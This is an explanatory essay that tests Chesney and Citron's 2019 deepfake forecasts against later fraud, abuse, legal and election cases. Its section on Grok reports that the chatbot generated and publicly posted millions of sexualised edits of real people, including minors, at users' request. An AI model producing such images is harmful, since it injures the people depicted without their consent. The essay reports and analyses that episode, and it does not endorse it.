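# Chesney and Citron's 2019 forecast of deepfake threats and the "liar's dividend"

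## What did Chesney and Citron predict?

*Deep Fakes: A Looming Challenge for Privacy, Democracy, and National Security* (2019), by the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, is an article about realistic fake recordings of real people and the damage they expected these to do. Chesney taught at the University of Texas and had co-founded Lawfare, a website on national security law. Citron had written a book on online abuse, *Hate Crimes in Cyberspace* (2014), and was vice president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a non-profit that opposes the sharing of intimate images without consent. The article covers subjects ranging from fake pornography to covert action by foreign spies. Chesney and Citron also listed benefits, such as giving people with paralysis their own voices back, and weighed remedies, including a change to online platforms' legal immunity.

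Chesney and Citron sketched their ideas in February 2018 in a Lawfare post, *Deepfakes* (2018). They finished a full draft on 14 July 2018 and posted it a week later on SSRN, a website for working papers. The *California Law Review* published the final version in December 2019. Most of its forecasts date from 2018, some of them word for word, though Chesney and Citron toned down a few lines before publication. In the draft, they expected fakes that were "nearly impossible to debunk" and wrote that "induced panic will be more damaging in the future," but they cut both phrases from the final version.

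Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, trace the word "deepfake" to Reddit in November 2017, when a user posted fabricated sex videos made by face-swapping. Chesney and Citron broadened it to cover all hyper-realistic digital falsification of images, video and audio. Today the word usually means realistic audio, video or imagery, made or altered with machine learning, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, for example by cutting, slowing or miscaptioning a real recording. Paris and Donovan (2019) coined that term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*.

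### The technology they knew

In early 2018 deepfake tools were crude but already public. A free desktop program called FakeApp, launched that January, let anyone try a face swap, the *Daily American* reported. Chesney and Citron describe how a *New York Times* reporter used it to put his own face on the actor Chris Pratt. He needed 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of Pratt, and the result was only semi-realistic. To make a convincing video of himself as the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel, he had to find an experienced helper. Private people could be targeted too. One user of the chat service Discord boasted of a "pretty good" sex video of a former schoolmate, made from about 380 photos from her social media accounts.

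Older speech synthesis systems cut a speaker's recordings into fragments and reassembled them, while newer ones, such as Google DeepMind's WaveNet, used neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. The startup Lyrebird had posted voice imitations of Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton praising its product. University of Washington researchers had altered video of Obama so that he appeared to say words he had not said in the original footage. They chose him partly because so much footage of him was available for the system to learn from.

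The two lawyers were most impressed by the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which sets two neural networks against each other. The generator makes a sample meant to resemble its training data, such as a photograph of a face. The discriminator rates how convincing the sample is. The generator then adjusts and makes another, and the loop runs far faster than any human reviewer could work. Chesney and Citron concluded that the method was "sure to lead" to ever more convincing fakes. Other methods have since emerged alongside it, notably diffusion models, which Liu and colleagues credit with transforming text-to-image generation. The forecasts depend only on fakes getting better and easier to make, not on GANs in particular.

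### Why they expected the harm to spread

Chesney and Citron predicted that user-friendly deepfake tools would become available in ordinary shops and on black markets, and that no safeguards would prevent this. Following Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum's book *The Future of Violence*, they argued that dangerous technologies tend to spread unless making them requires a scarce input that a government can control, such as the plutonium or highly enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. Deepfakes mainly require know-how, and the people who have it often want to share it, academics by publishing and companies by selling.

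A generation earlier, a forger who wanted a mass audience had to get past newspaper or television editors. Social media removed most of that barrier to distribution. Platforms take down some material, but they screen very little for accuracy.

Chesney and Citron then used psychology to explain why fakes would spread easily. In an information cascade, people stop relying on what they know themselves, assume that others have checked a claim, and pass it on, which makes it look more credible with every share. People are also drawn to what is new and negative. They cited a 2018 study of 126,000 stories on Twitter by Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues, which found that users were 70 percent more likely to retweet false news than true. Bots spread both at the same rate, so the difference came from humans. Finally, users and ranking algorithms together create filter bubbles, which surround each person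 with material they agree with. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had found that people who read fake news almost never saw a fact-check that might have corrected it.

The correction of a fake arrives late or reaches the wrong people. Delay matters most at what the article calls a decisional chokepoint, a short period in which someone makes an irreversible decision. Chesney and Citron's first example is a sports draft, where teams take turns picking new players. They based it on the case of Laremy Tunsil, an American football prospect. Just before the 2016 draft, someone released a video of him smoking marijuana, which may have cost him as much as $16 million. The video was genuine, but a fake would have done the same damage, because the teams that passed him over could not take back their picks once the truth came out. The last days before a vote are also a chokepoint, and Chesney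 and Citron thought a diplomatic summit was too.

The argument is good, but almost none of its evidence concerns deepfakes, because there were hardly any to study outside pornography. The Twitter data are about news stories in general, and Chesney and Citron extrapolate from "false stories spread faster" to "fake videos will spread faster and do more harm."

Chesney and Citron open with the example of Emma González, who survived the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018 and became a prominent campaigner for gun control. A *Teen Vogue* video showed her tearing up a paper target. Someone altered a picture of this to show her tearing up the US Constitution and passed it off as real. A clumsier fake of the video followed, which the actor Adam Baldwin sent to a quarter of a million followers.

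Chesney and Citron gave three reasons why this did not turn out worse. The genuine image was already in wide circulation, so people could check the fakes quickly. Journalists were following the Parkland students closely and debunked the fakes, which were also poorly made. These conditions would not always hold. A wholly invented scene has no original to compare it with, journalists do not follow ordinary people closely, and the quality of fakes was improving every month.

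The harm Chesney and Citron report is mostly conjecture. They wrote that "many believed the fakes" without giving a number, and that González had "likely suffered some degree of anguish." In the draft, they also wrote that her family and friends "surely" suffered harassment, but they left this claim out of the published version. Their account doesn't mention machine learning either, so the fake they use to introduce the deepfake problem seems to have been made with conventional editing tools.

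Paris and Donovan objected on roughly this point three months before the article appeared in print. They argued that successful deception had never required advanced technology and that deepfakes were not a new threat to democracy. They had a recent example. In the spring of 2019, a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, altered to make her speech sound slurred, drew more than 3 million views, according to *Valley News*. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* explains that the footage had been slowed down. Chesney and Citron did not deny that lies are old. They reply, in effect, that a deepfake is more believable than other lies and better hides the liar's role. Only later cases could settle whether that difference matters much in practice.

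### The forecasts

The table lists the article's main forecasts so readers can compare them with events, and keeps Chesney and Citron's wording to show how firmly they committed themselves. In the table, the liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing a true accusation or authentic recording as fake, which is easier when the public knows about fakes. An immutable life log is a tamper-proof record of a person's movements and words, which a company would sell as an alibi against deepfakes.

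| Forecast | Wording in *Deep Fakes* | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The tools spread quickly beyond experts | "sure to diffuse rapidly" | Certain |
| Most victims of fake sex videos are female | "In all likelihood" | Probable |
| Criminals use deepfakes for extortion and fraud | "no shortage of harmful exploitations"; blackmailers "might use" them | Certain for exploitation in general, possible for blackmail |
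| People sabotage rivals in work, business, sport and love | people "will have the capacity to deal significant blows" | Certain, but only about capacity |
| A deepfake changes the result of an election | "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later" | Certain, if "executed and timed well enough" |
| Deepfakes play a part in armed conflict | "There is no doubt" | Certain |
| Deepfakes cause public panic | they "increase the chances" | A higher risk, of no stated size |
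| Trust in public and private institutions falls | "will erode trust" | Certain, by no stated amount |
| Guilty people dismiss real recordings as fake, and more people believe them | "some will try"; liars "will become more credible" | Certain |
| No reliable general detector arrives soon | "far from clear that such technology will emerge in the near future" | Doubt, not denial |
| Companies profit from selling immutable life logs | "We predict the development of a profitable new service" | Explicit prediction |

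Chesney and Citron called a life-log service "not hard to imagine" in their February 2018 Lawfare post, then predicted it more firmly in the published article. They tied the prediction to a worst case in which fakes are cheap and neither detection nor law can cope. They conceded that few individuals might want to give up so much privacy, and thought employers were more likely customers. If the market never appeared, that could mean either that the forecast was wrong or that the worst case had not happened.

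The table omits much of what readers remember from the article because Chesney and Citron introduced it with "imagine," "could" or "might" and did not predict it. A video released the day before an election shows a candidate making an inflammatory statement. Emergency officials "announce" a missile strike on Los Angeles. In a leaked phone call, the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, calls for a cover-up of an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta. The published version lists eleven such scenarios, up from nine in the Lawfare post. Because the scenarios only illustrate kinds of harm, Chesney and Citron would not be wrong if no one ever faked a missile warning, and a real case would show only that they chose a good example. Some scenarios are harder to separate from predictions. The authors added after the draft that fraudulent kidnapping claims backed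 by fake audio or video "might prove more effective" at extracting ransom, which is close to a prediction but commits them to very little.

### How to check them

The article's larger problem is that it contains almost no dates and no probabilities. Chesney and Citron wrote that malicious uses would come "sooner rather than later" and that the real world would "not lag far behind" the screenwriters. Their closest thing to a timetable comes from Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist, who put conclusive detection "decades away."

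Rebecca Crootof, a legal researcher at Yale whom Chesney and Citron thank in the article, made a more exact prediction than they did. In June 2018, according to Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections?* (2018), she bet that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. To count, the video had to get more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it.

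One clear case would confirm the election forecast in the table, but no number of elections without one could refute it, because "sooner or later" sets no deadline. The forecast also requires the fake to be well timed, so any fake that failed to change a result was perhaps not timed well enough. The claim about sabotage is nearly as hard to refute, since people can have a capacity without using it. Other forecasts are easier to test. A careful count showing that most victims of sexual deepfakes were men would have proved Chesney and Citron wrong, and a cheap detector that worked on everything would have shown their pessimism about detection to be wrong within a year or two. The life-log market forecast is in between, because it has no deadline but each year without customers counts against it.

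"Did it come true?" is also too coarse a question for most of these forecasts. It helps to separate whether the predicted thing happened at all from how often it happened. For some forecasts, a single documented incident is enough to show that it happened. Measuring how often requires counts, which depend on who was looking and what they called a deepfake. A tally that includes cheap fakes or labelled parody will be much larger than one that does not.

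Effect is whether the thing changed what people believed, decided or suffered. It is the hardest of the three to establish, and the evidence needed depends on the harm. A woman whose face is put into a sex video is injured whether or not any viewer believes it is real. But millions of people can watch a fake video of a candidate without any of them changing their vote. To show that the video changed the election result, someone would have to estimate how many votes it moved and compare that number with the margin of victory.

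## Have deepfakes harmed individuals and businesses as forecast?

Chesney and Citron sorted the harm to individuals and businesses into exploitation and sabotage. Exploitation means using someone's identity to take something from them or abuse them, as in fake pornography, blackmail and fraud. Sabotage means wrecking a rival's prospects. Sexual exploitation was already under way, so it needed little forecasting. *Deep Fakes* mentions a Reddit forum for fake sex videos of female celebrities that had gathered more than 100,000 users before it closed.

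### Sexual deepfakes

Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold detection software, published the first widely cited count of deepfake videos in *The State of Deepfakes* (2019). It found 14,678 online, nearly double its total from December 2018, and 96 percent were pornographic. On the deepfake pornography sites it studied, all the victims were women. Chesney and Citron's prediction that most victims would be female had therefore come true before the *California Law Review* published it.

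The forum MrDeepFakes hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, about three times Deeptrace's count for the whole internet. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) cite that figure, from researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego, in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation. By the time the forum shut down in 2025, public video sites had become a poor guide to the scale of the problem. A "nudify" tool turns an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, which the user can keep on a phone or send to a few friends, where researchers won't count it.

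Schoolchildren have made explicit deepfakes of each other. In October 2023, two American high school students learned that classmates had made fake explicit images of them from public social media photos (Miers, 2025, *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*). The child-safety non-profit Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for a March 2025 report, and about 6 percent said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, while 2 percent admitted making one of somebody else. Both numbers depend on what young people know and will admit, and the second is probably too low.

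Chesney and Citron partly foresaw this. They cited the Discord user who had made a deepfake of a former schoolmate, but they did so to make a point about gender and did not go on to discuss schools or children making deepfakes. His method needed hundreds of photos, so he could target only people who had posted many pictures of themselves, a limit that nudify tools removed.

### The Grok episode

The largest documented burst of sexual deepfakes came from a mainstream company, Elon Musk's xAI, which owns the social network X and makes the chatbot Grok. In late 2025, users could ask Grok's account on X to alter a photo of a real person, and it would post the result publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's post, according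 to Conger and colleagues.

The *Times* reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, used AI to help sort a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as sexualised. That rate implies about 3 million sexualised images out of 4.6 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* (2026).

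The two totals differ partly because the Center counted men and children too. It also used a broad definition that included people in swimwear, so a bikini edit counted the same as a far more degrading picture. Neither method could distinguish edits the person had agreed to from those they had not, and some users, including Musk, posted edited pictures of themselves. The totals therefore count images, not victims. But even if only a tenth of the *Times* figure were edits that real women had not agreed to, that would still be 180,000 images in nine days.

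The estimate for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Because that count is so small, the true total could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone, and any mistakes by the AI that helped sort the images would add to the uncertainty. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the sample doesn't establish that figure as a minimum.

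Women were again the main targets. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud examined 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January. He found people in minimal clothing in 53 percent of them, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women.

X limited image-making to paying users on 8 January and a week later barred the Grok account from showing real people in revealing clothes. Neither rule covered Grok's separate app and website. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit material still on the platform. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, was still posting updates on its Grok investigation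 in October, and the European Commission had not finished its own by December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the Commission assessed Grok.

Deepfake tools spread beyond experts, as Chesney and Citron had predicted, but they described nothing like a major social network building such a tool into its own service and publishing the output.

### Extortion and fraud

Chesney and Citron thought blackmailers might use fakes to demand money, business secrets or real nude images. James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, tried to get nude images this way. He harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio. He made fake videos of one woman having sex with her father and sent them to her co-workers.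 He also demanded nude photos from his victims' mothers, threatening to circulate explicit images of their daughters if they refused. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone.

Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026, and in September a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, as Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The sentence also covers cyberstalking and obscene images of children, so it doesn't show what the penalty for a deepfake alone would be. Chesney and Citron had warned that local police often neglect online abuse and that only extreme cases would get their attention. Local police did charge Strahler with misdemeanours early on, but he went back to harassing women after his release and stopped only when the FBI took over.

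The article also warned that fake sex videos could cost people jobs. Its evidence was a 2009 Microsoft study of how employers use search results, which did not examine deepfakes. Strahler's messages to co-workers show that an abuser may target a victim's workplace, but not how often victims lose jobs this way.

Chesney and Citron wrote about fraud using stolen identities in general and fake kidnappings in particular. The frauds that became famous instead used a boss's voice. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in 2019, criminals with a cloned voice posed as the chief executive of a German parent company and got the head of its British subsidiary to transfer $243,000. The story came from the subsidiary's insurer, Euler Hermes, which did not name the company. No recording became public, so the claim that software made the voice rests on the insurer's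 judgement.

Five years later, a deepfake scam took about a hundred times as much from Arup, a British engineering company. In early 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the chief financial officer (CFO). The employee suspected a scam at first, but then joined a video call with what looked like the CFO and several colleagues, all of them fake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million). Hong Kong police said the criminals had used publicly available footage.

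The call's success is not very surprising. Arisoy and colleagues showed volunteers real and deepfake videos of celebrities, and the volunteers accepted 27 percent of the fakes as real, and 32 percent when they knew the face well. They could watch the silent clips for as long as they liked, whereas an employee taking instructions from the finance chief has less time and much less reason to look for flaws.

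Official loss figures do not isolate deepfakes. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first gave AI its own section in its report on 2025. It logged 22,364 complaints involving AI, out of more than a million, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 percent of the $20.877 billion total, according to SecureWorld (2026), in *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*. The count covers complaints that "referenced AI", which could mean a cloned voice but also a chatbot that wrote the scammer's messages. The count could also be too low, as the FBI said according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, since someone fooled by a good fake may never learn that AI was involved.

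The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams, which tend to involve large losses with or without AI, account for $632 million of the AI losses, so the higher average doesn't show that AI makes fraud more lucrative. The crime closest to the Arup theft is business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. It cost victims $3 billion in 2025, but the FBI center, IC3, doesn't give the AI share in its summary of losses by crime type. Deepfake fraud happens, and single thefts can be huge, but nobody can yet say how much of the total loss it causes.

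### Sabotage at Pikesville

In January 2024, a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to make antisemitic remarks and racist remarks about Black students. The school district put him on leave. Strangers sent him threats, and police guarded his home. His union said early on that the recording was an AI fake, but many people did not believe it.

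In April, Baltimore County police arrested Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director. Eiswert had been looking into whether Darien had misused school money, and police said Darien made the recording in retaliation. Forensic analysts had found traces of AI generation in the audio, along with background noise added afterwards to make it more convincing. Their analysis helped clear Eiswert but could not show who had made the recording. Detectives identified Darien by tracing the email account that had first sent the clip to teachers, and they found that he had used the school's network to search for AI tools. A year later, he took an Alford plea to a charge of disrupting school operations, meaning that he did not admit guilt but conceded that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him. He received four months in jail.

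This is close to what Chesney and Citron described: a workplace enemy, a fake racist outburst and a correction that came months too late. It is also stronger evidence than the altered picture of Emma González against Paris and Donovan's view that deception never needed advanced technology. Darien could have started a rumour without AI, but it would hardly have been as convincing as what sounded like the principal's own voice. The damage was serious, but Eiswert went on to lead another school in the county.

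One case cannot show how common such sabotage is. The article also describes a corporate version, in which a fake of a chief executive derails a merger or a bid for a government contract. No example of this seems to be as well documented as the Pikesville case.

### Section 230 and the Take It Down Act

Chesney and Citron doubted that victims would achieve much by suing the people who make deepfakes, who are often anonymous, abroad or broke. They considered holding platforms liable instead, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 limits such liability. It forbids courts to treat a platform as the publisher or speaker of what somebody else posts, and separately protects platforms that remove offensive material in good faith. Its exceptions include federal crimes and intellectual property. Courts have read this immunity so broadly that it has protected sites that solicited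 illegal content. A woman who found a fake sex video of herself on such a site had no legal way to make the site remove it, unless she could claim something like copyright in the source photo.

Their remedy was to make the shield conditional. A platform would keep it only by showing that it had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent illegal uses of its service, and what counted as reasonable would grow stricter as detection improved. They saw that nervous platforms might delete lawful speech, so they suggested safeguards:

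- an expiry date for the amendment, with data on removals so that Congress could judge whether to renew it
- caps on damages
- protection against lawsuits meant to silence critics
- a rule that victims must notify the platform and give it time to respond before suing

Congress took a narrower route with the Take It Down Act, which it passed on 28 April 2025 and President Trump signed on 19 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The Act immediately made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Platforms had a year to set up a way for victims to request removal, and must now take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make "reasonable efforts" to deal with known identical copies, as Digital Policy Alert notes, which is similar to the article's wording.

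The Act only slightly resembles what Chesney and Citron proposed. They wanted a general duty of care that covered all illegal deepfakes and that victims could enforce in court. The Act covers only intimate images, applies only after someone complains, and leaves enforcement against platforms to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It does not amend Section 230. Congress was stricter than Chesney and Citron about speed, however. They had approvingly quoted the view that social networks with millions of posts a day could not plausibly answer complaints within a day or two.

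The FTC reminded 15 large companies, including X, of the removal duty in writing before it began enforcing the duty on 19 May 2026 (FTC, 2026). It then sent warning letters to 12 nudify services that appeared to offer victims no way to request removal, threatening civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In September, the FTC was asking the public to report platforms that missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

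Miers accepts that non-consensual intimate images do serious harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship." That worry has some basis, because a platform that wrongly leaves an image up risks a large penalty, while the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. For a platform with 48 hours to decide, deleting is the safe choice, which a dishonest complainant can exploit.

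Defenders can reply that the Act covers a narrow class of images with little value to public debate, and that a complainant must sign the request and state in good faith that the image is non-consensual. Delay also does harm, because copies spread and become harder to remove. Chesney and Citron's constitutional argument is compatible with this reply. They read the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Alvarez*, on lying about military honours, as ruling out a general ban on deepfakes but leaving room for narrow prohibitions of harmful ones. The reply is convincing about the crime of publishing but less convincing about the deadline. Congress also left out the expiry date and the data on removals, and without that data it will be hard to find out how much lawful material platforms delete.

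The Act would have done little about Grok in January. Its removal duty did not take effect for another four months, and it defines an intimate image by nudity or sexual conduct, so it probably doesn't cover many of the bikini pictures. Some governments have since banned the tools themselves. An EU ban on nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Minnesota also passed a ban, which xAI is challenging as a violation of free speech. Masnick thinks people should shun nudify apps but considers the Minnesota law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

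People who appear in Grok's images are also suing xAI, as Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn report on the website Techdirt. Section 230 may hinder them less than Chesney and Citron feared, because it protects a platform from liability for what other people post, and here xAI's own chatbot made and posted the pictures.

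## Have deepfakes changed elections or endangered national security?

In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron made two forecasts about elections. The first is that a well-executed, well-timed deepfake is "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later." Good timing means releasing the fake at a decisional chokepoint, such as the last days before a vote, when it can still circulate but the victim has too little time to debunk it. The second is that, in a larger number of cases, fakes will "at least cast a shadow of illegitimacy" over the vote. Only a pattern of cases could confirm the second forecast.

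Chesney and Citron's example was the 2017 French presidential election, which involved no deepfake. Russian operatives stole many messages and documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, altered some to look incriminating, and posted them online before the vote. Chesney and Citron gave several reasons why the operation failed. The Russians did sloppy work that investigators could trace. Macron's staff had planted false documents in their own system, so readers had reason to distrust anything leaked from it. Even the doctored material was not very scandalous, and the campaign and the press had enough time to point out the flaws. Chesney and Citron called it "a bullet dodged" and imagined a worse version, in which a more damning forgery appears just as polls open, or a convincing recording shows Macron saying something shocking.

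Macron won with about 66 percent of the vote, so a better forgery would have had to make roughly one voter in six switch sides to change the result. The episode is good evidence that a foreign state will try to sway an election with forgeries, but we can learn little from it about whether a better one would have worked.

### Two late fakes

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters there received phone calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. The caller ID showed the personal mobile number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state party chair who was helping to run Biden's write-in campaign, according to Fortune (2024). Steve Kramer, a political consultant who was working for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, was behind the calls and later defended them in an interview with CyberScoop.

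The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, fined Kramer $6 million in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). It charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls, then doubled the total because the offence was egregious. The calls may have reached more than 3,000 people, since that figure is only the basis for the fine. The law Kramer broke forbids faking a caller ID, so he could have faced the same penalty if he had hired a human impressionist.

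The day before the vote, state officials said publicly that the voice appeared to be artificial. Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. Nobody has shown how many people stayed home because of the call, which would require comparing turnout among the people Kramer called with turnout among similar voters he didn't call.

The Irish case was more sophisticated. On 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, an account called RTÉ News AI posted what looked like a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. A fake newsreader announced that Catherine Connolly, the front-runner, had withdrawn. A fake Connolly confirmed it "with great regret," and a fake political correspondent explained that Friday's vote was cancelled and that her opponent, Heather Humphreys, would become president automatically. The story was somewhat plausible because another candidate, Jim Gavin,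 had stopped campaigning earlier that month. *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) and the Hope and Courage Collective, describes the clip as highly convincing and free of many usual giveaways, such as garbled text or speech out of sync with the lips.

Estimates of the video's reach differ widely. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) gives almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares on Facebook, while The Journal mentions a reported 160,000 views. The Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* says tens of thousands of people also saw it on X.

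Accounts of how quickly the video came down don't quite agree either. Art O'Leary, who runs Ireland's electoral commission, told a parliamentary committee that his office caught it "within minutes," according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. In the Irish Examiner's *Disinformation, the electoral register, abuse of politicians*, he said that a colleague spotted it late on Tuesday, the commission alerted Meta before midnight, and the account was gone when he got up at four. But The Irish Times reported that the video was live for almost 12 hours. If O'Leary's 4 a.m. and the newspaper's 12 hours are both right, the video went up on Tuesday afternoon and the commission took hours to notice. RTÉ reported that the YouTube channel that carried the video was still active on Wednesday morning, although YouTube had labelled the clip as AI-generated.

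Even on the slower account, Facebook removed the video about two days before polls opened. Connolly then won by almost 490,000 votes, roughly three times the highest view count, so this election is a poor test of whether a late fake can tip a result. The electoral commission, Coimisiún Toghcháin, may have better evidence of an effect. It surveyed the same 1,312 people three times, and the second round ran from 17 to 23 October, so some of them answered before the video appeared and some after. Its summary of the results, *Presidential Election Study Gives Insights on Voter and Non-Voter Motivations and Experiences* (2026), reports nothing about the video.

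The deepfakes in New Hampshire and Ireland were unlikely to change the result, because each targeted a candidate who was far ahead. Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023 came closer to the conditions Chesney and Citron had in mind. Two days before the vote, as the legally required pre-election silence began, a fake recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss rigging the election. His party lost to Robert Fico's by about five percentage points. The loss is consistent with the forecast, but the party might have lost anyway, and nobody has separated the effect of the recording from everything else that moved voters that week.

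The forecast about legitimacy is also hard to settle. After the Irish vote, 84 percent of the commission's respondents agreed that elections are conducted in accordance with the law, though some measures of trust had fallen since the November 2024 general election. Deepfakes are not an obvious cause of that decline. More than half of the 172 false or misleading posts that ISD analysed attacked the integrity of the election during the campaign, typically by claiming that the vote or the nominations were rigged. A made-up quotation from a High Court judge, which someone could write without AI, got more than 100,000 views on X.

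### What the counts cover

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a research organisation based in Switzerland, made the widest count of generative AI incidents in elections. Its 2025 report, *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide*, covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. It records 215 incidents, with at least one in 80 percent of the countries. Candidates and parties produced a quarter of the incidents and foreign actors a fifth, while 46 percent had no known source.

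IPIE built the list from media reports, so it misses any fake that no journalist covered. India and the United States had 30 incidents each, and the countries with none were mostly small, according to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*. CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, suggests that thin press coverage and low internet use may explain the lack of reported incidents. It wrongly describes all 215 incidents as deepfake disinformation. IPIE counted every reported political use of generative AI, including voter targeting and candidates' self-promotional material. It classified 69 percent of the incidents as harmful, but that figure reflects how the reports portrayed them, and IPIE (2025) said that the impact on particular elections remains difficult to measure.

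Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, studied a shorter list of 78 cases compiled by the magazine WIRED. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Four of the other cases were financial scams that used a politician's face. The list also included a video that actually used a hired actor. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that the list might have many gaps, but noted that a similar one from the German Marshall Fund, covering a longer period, had only 133 entries.

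Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, searched social media and collected 231 deepfakes from the US campaign between May and December 2024, nearly eight times IPIE's American total for the whole year. Much of the gap probably comes from what was counted, since one incident in the news can involve many images and clips. The deepfakes spiked shortly before key election events, and engagement rose at the same times. This suggests that people who make deepfakes care about timing, as Chesney and Citron assumed. But because the study collected only deepfakes, it can't show how much of the whole election conversation was fake.

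In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, the week of the vote, and ran them through a detector they had trained. It flagged 5.9 percent as deepfakes. In a check on 1,220 images from the same data, it caught 77.9 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of the real images. At those error rates, about one flagged image in eight would be genuine, because real images are so much more common. But the detector would have missed more fakes than it wrongly flagged real images, so the true share would be nearer 6.6 percent.

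Livernoche and colleagues used "deepfake" for any AI-generated image, and about half of the images they found were harmless or had nothing to do with politics. On X, the flagged images made up 7.9 percent of the posts but drew 0.5 percent of the views, and politically harmful ones drew 0.1 percent. Realistic fabrications that resembled news photographs were less common but got more views than most other kinds of political deepfake.

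The 0.1 percent is the best available figure for scale, but it covers only still images posted on X during one week of one country's election. Livernoche and colleagues also left out reposts. Their method would have missed both the Biden robocall and the Facebook video of Connolly.

Monitoring during the Irish campaign also found relatively little AI-generated election content. In *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*, O'Brien and Culloty (2026) report that their team at EDMO Ireland, part of a European network that studies disinformation, flagged 177 items to platforms. Of these, 26 were AI-generated election content, most of it poor in quality, and 85 were other election disinformation. The platforms acted on half of the AI items, all of them on YouTube and TikTok.

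### Do cheap fakes matter more?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that political misinformation is not mainly an AI problem. They estimated that making something similar to each of the 39 deceptive cases without AI, for example by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Cheap fakes, which are made without AI, were also much more common than AI fakes. They cite the News Literacy Project, which found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI fakes in the 2024 US election, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1. One Indian example cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

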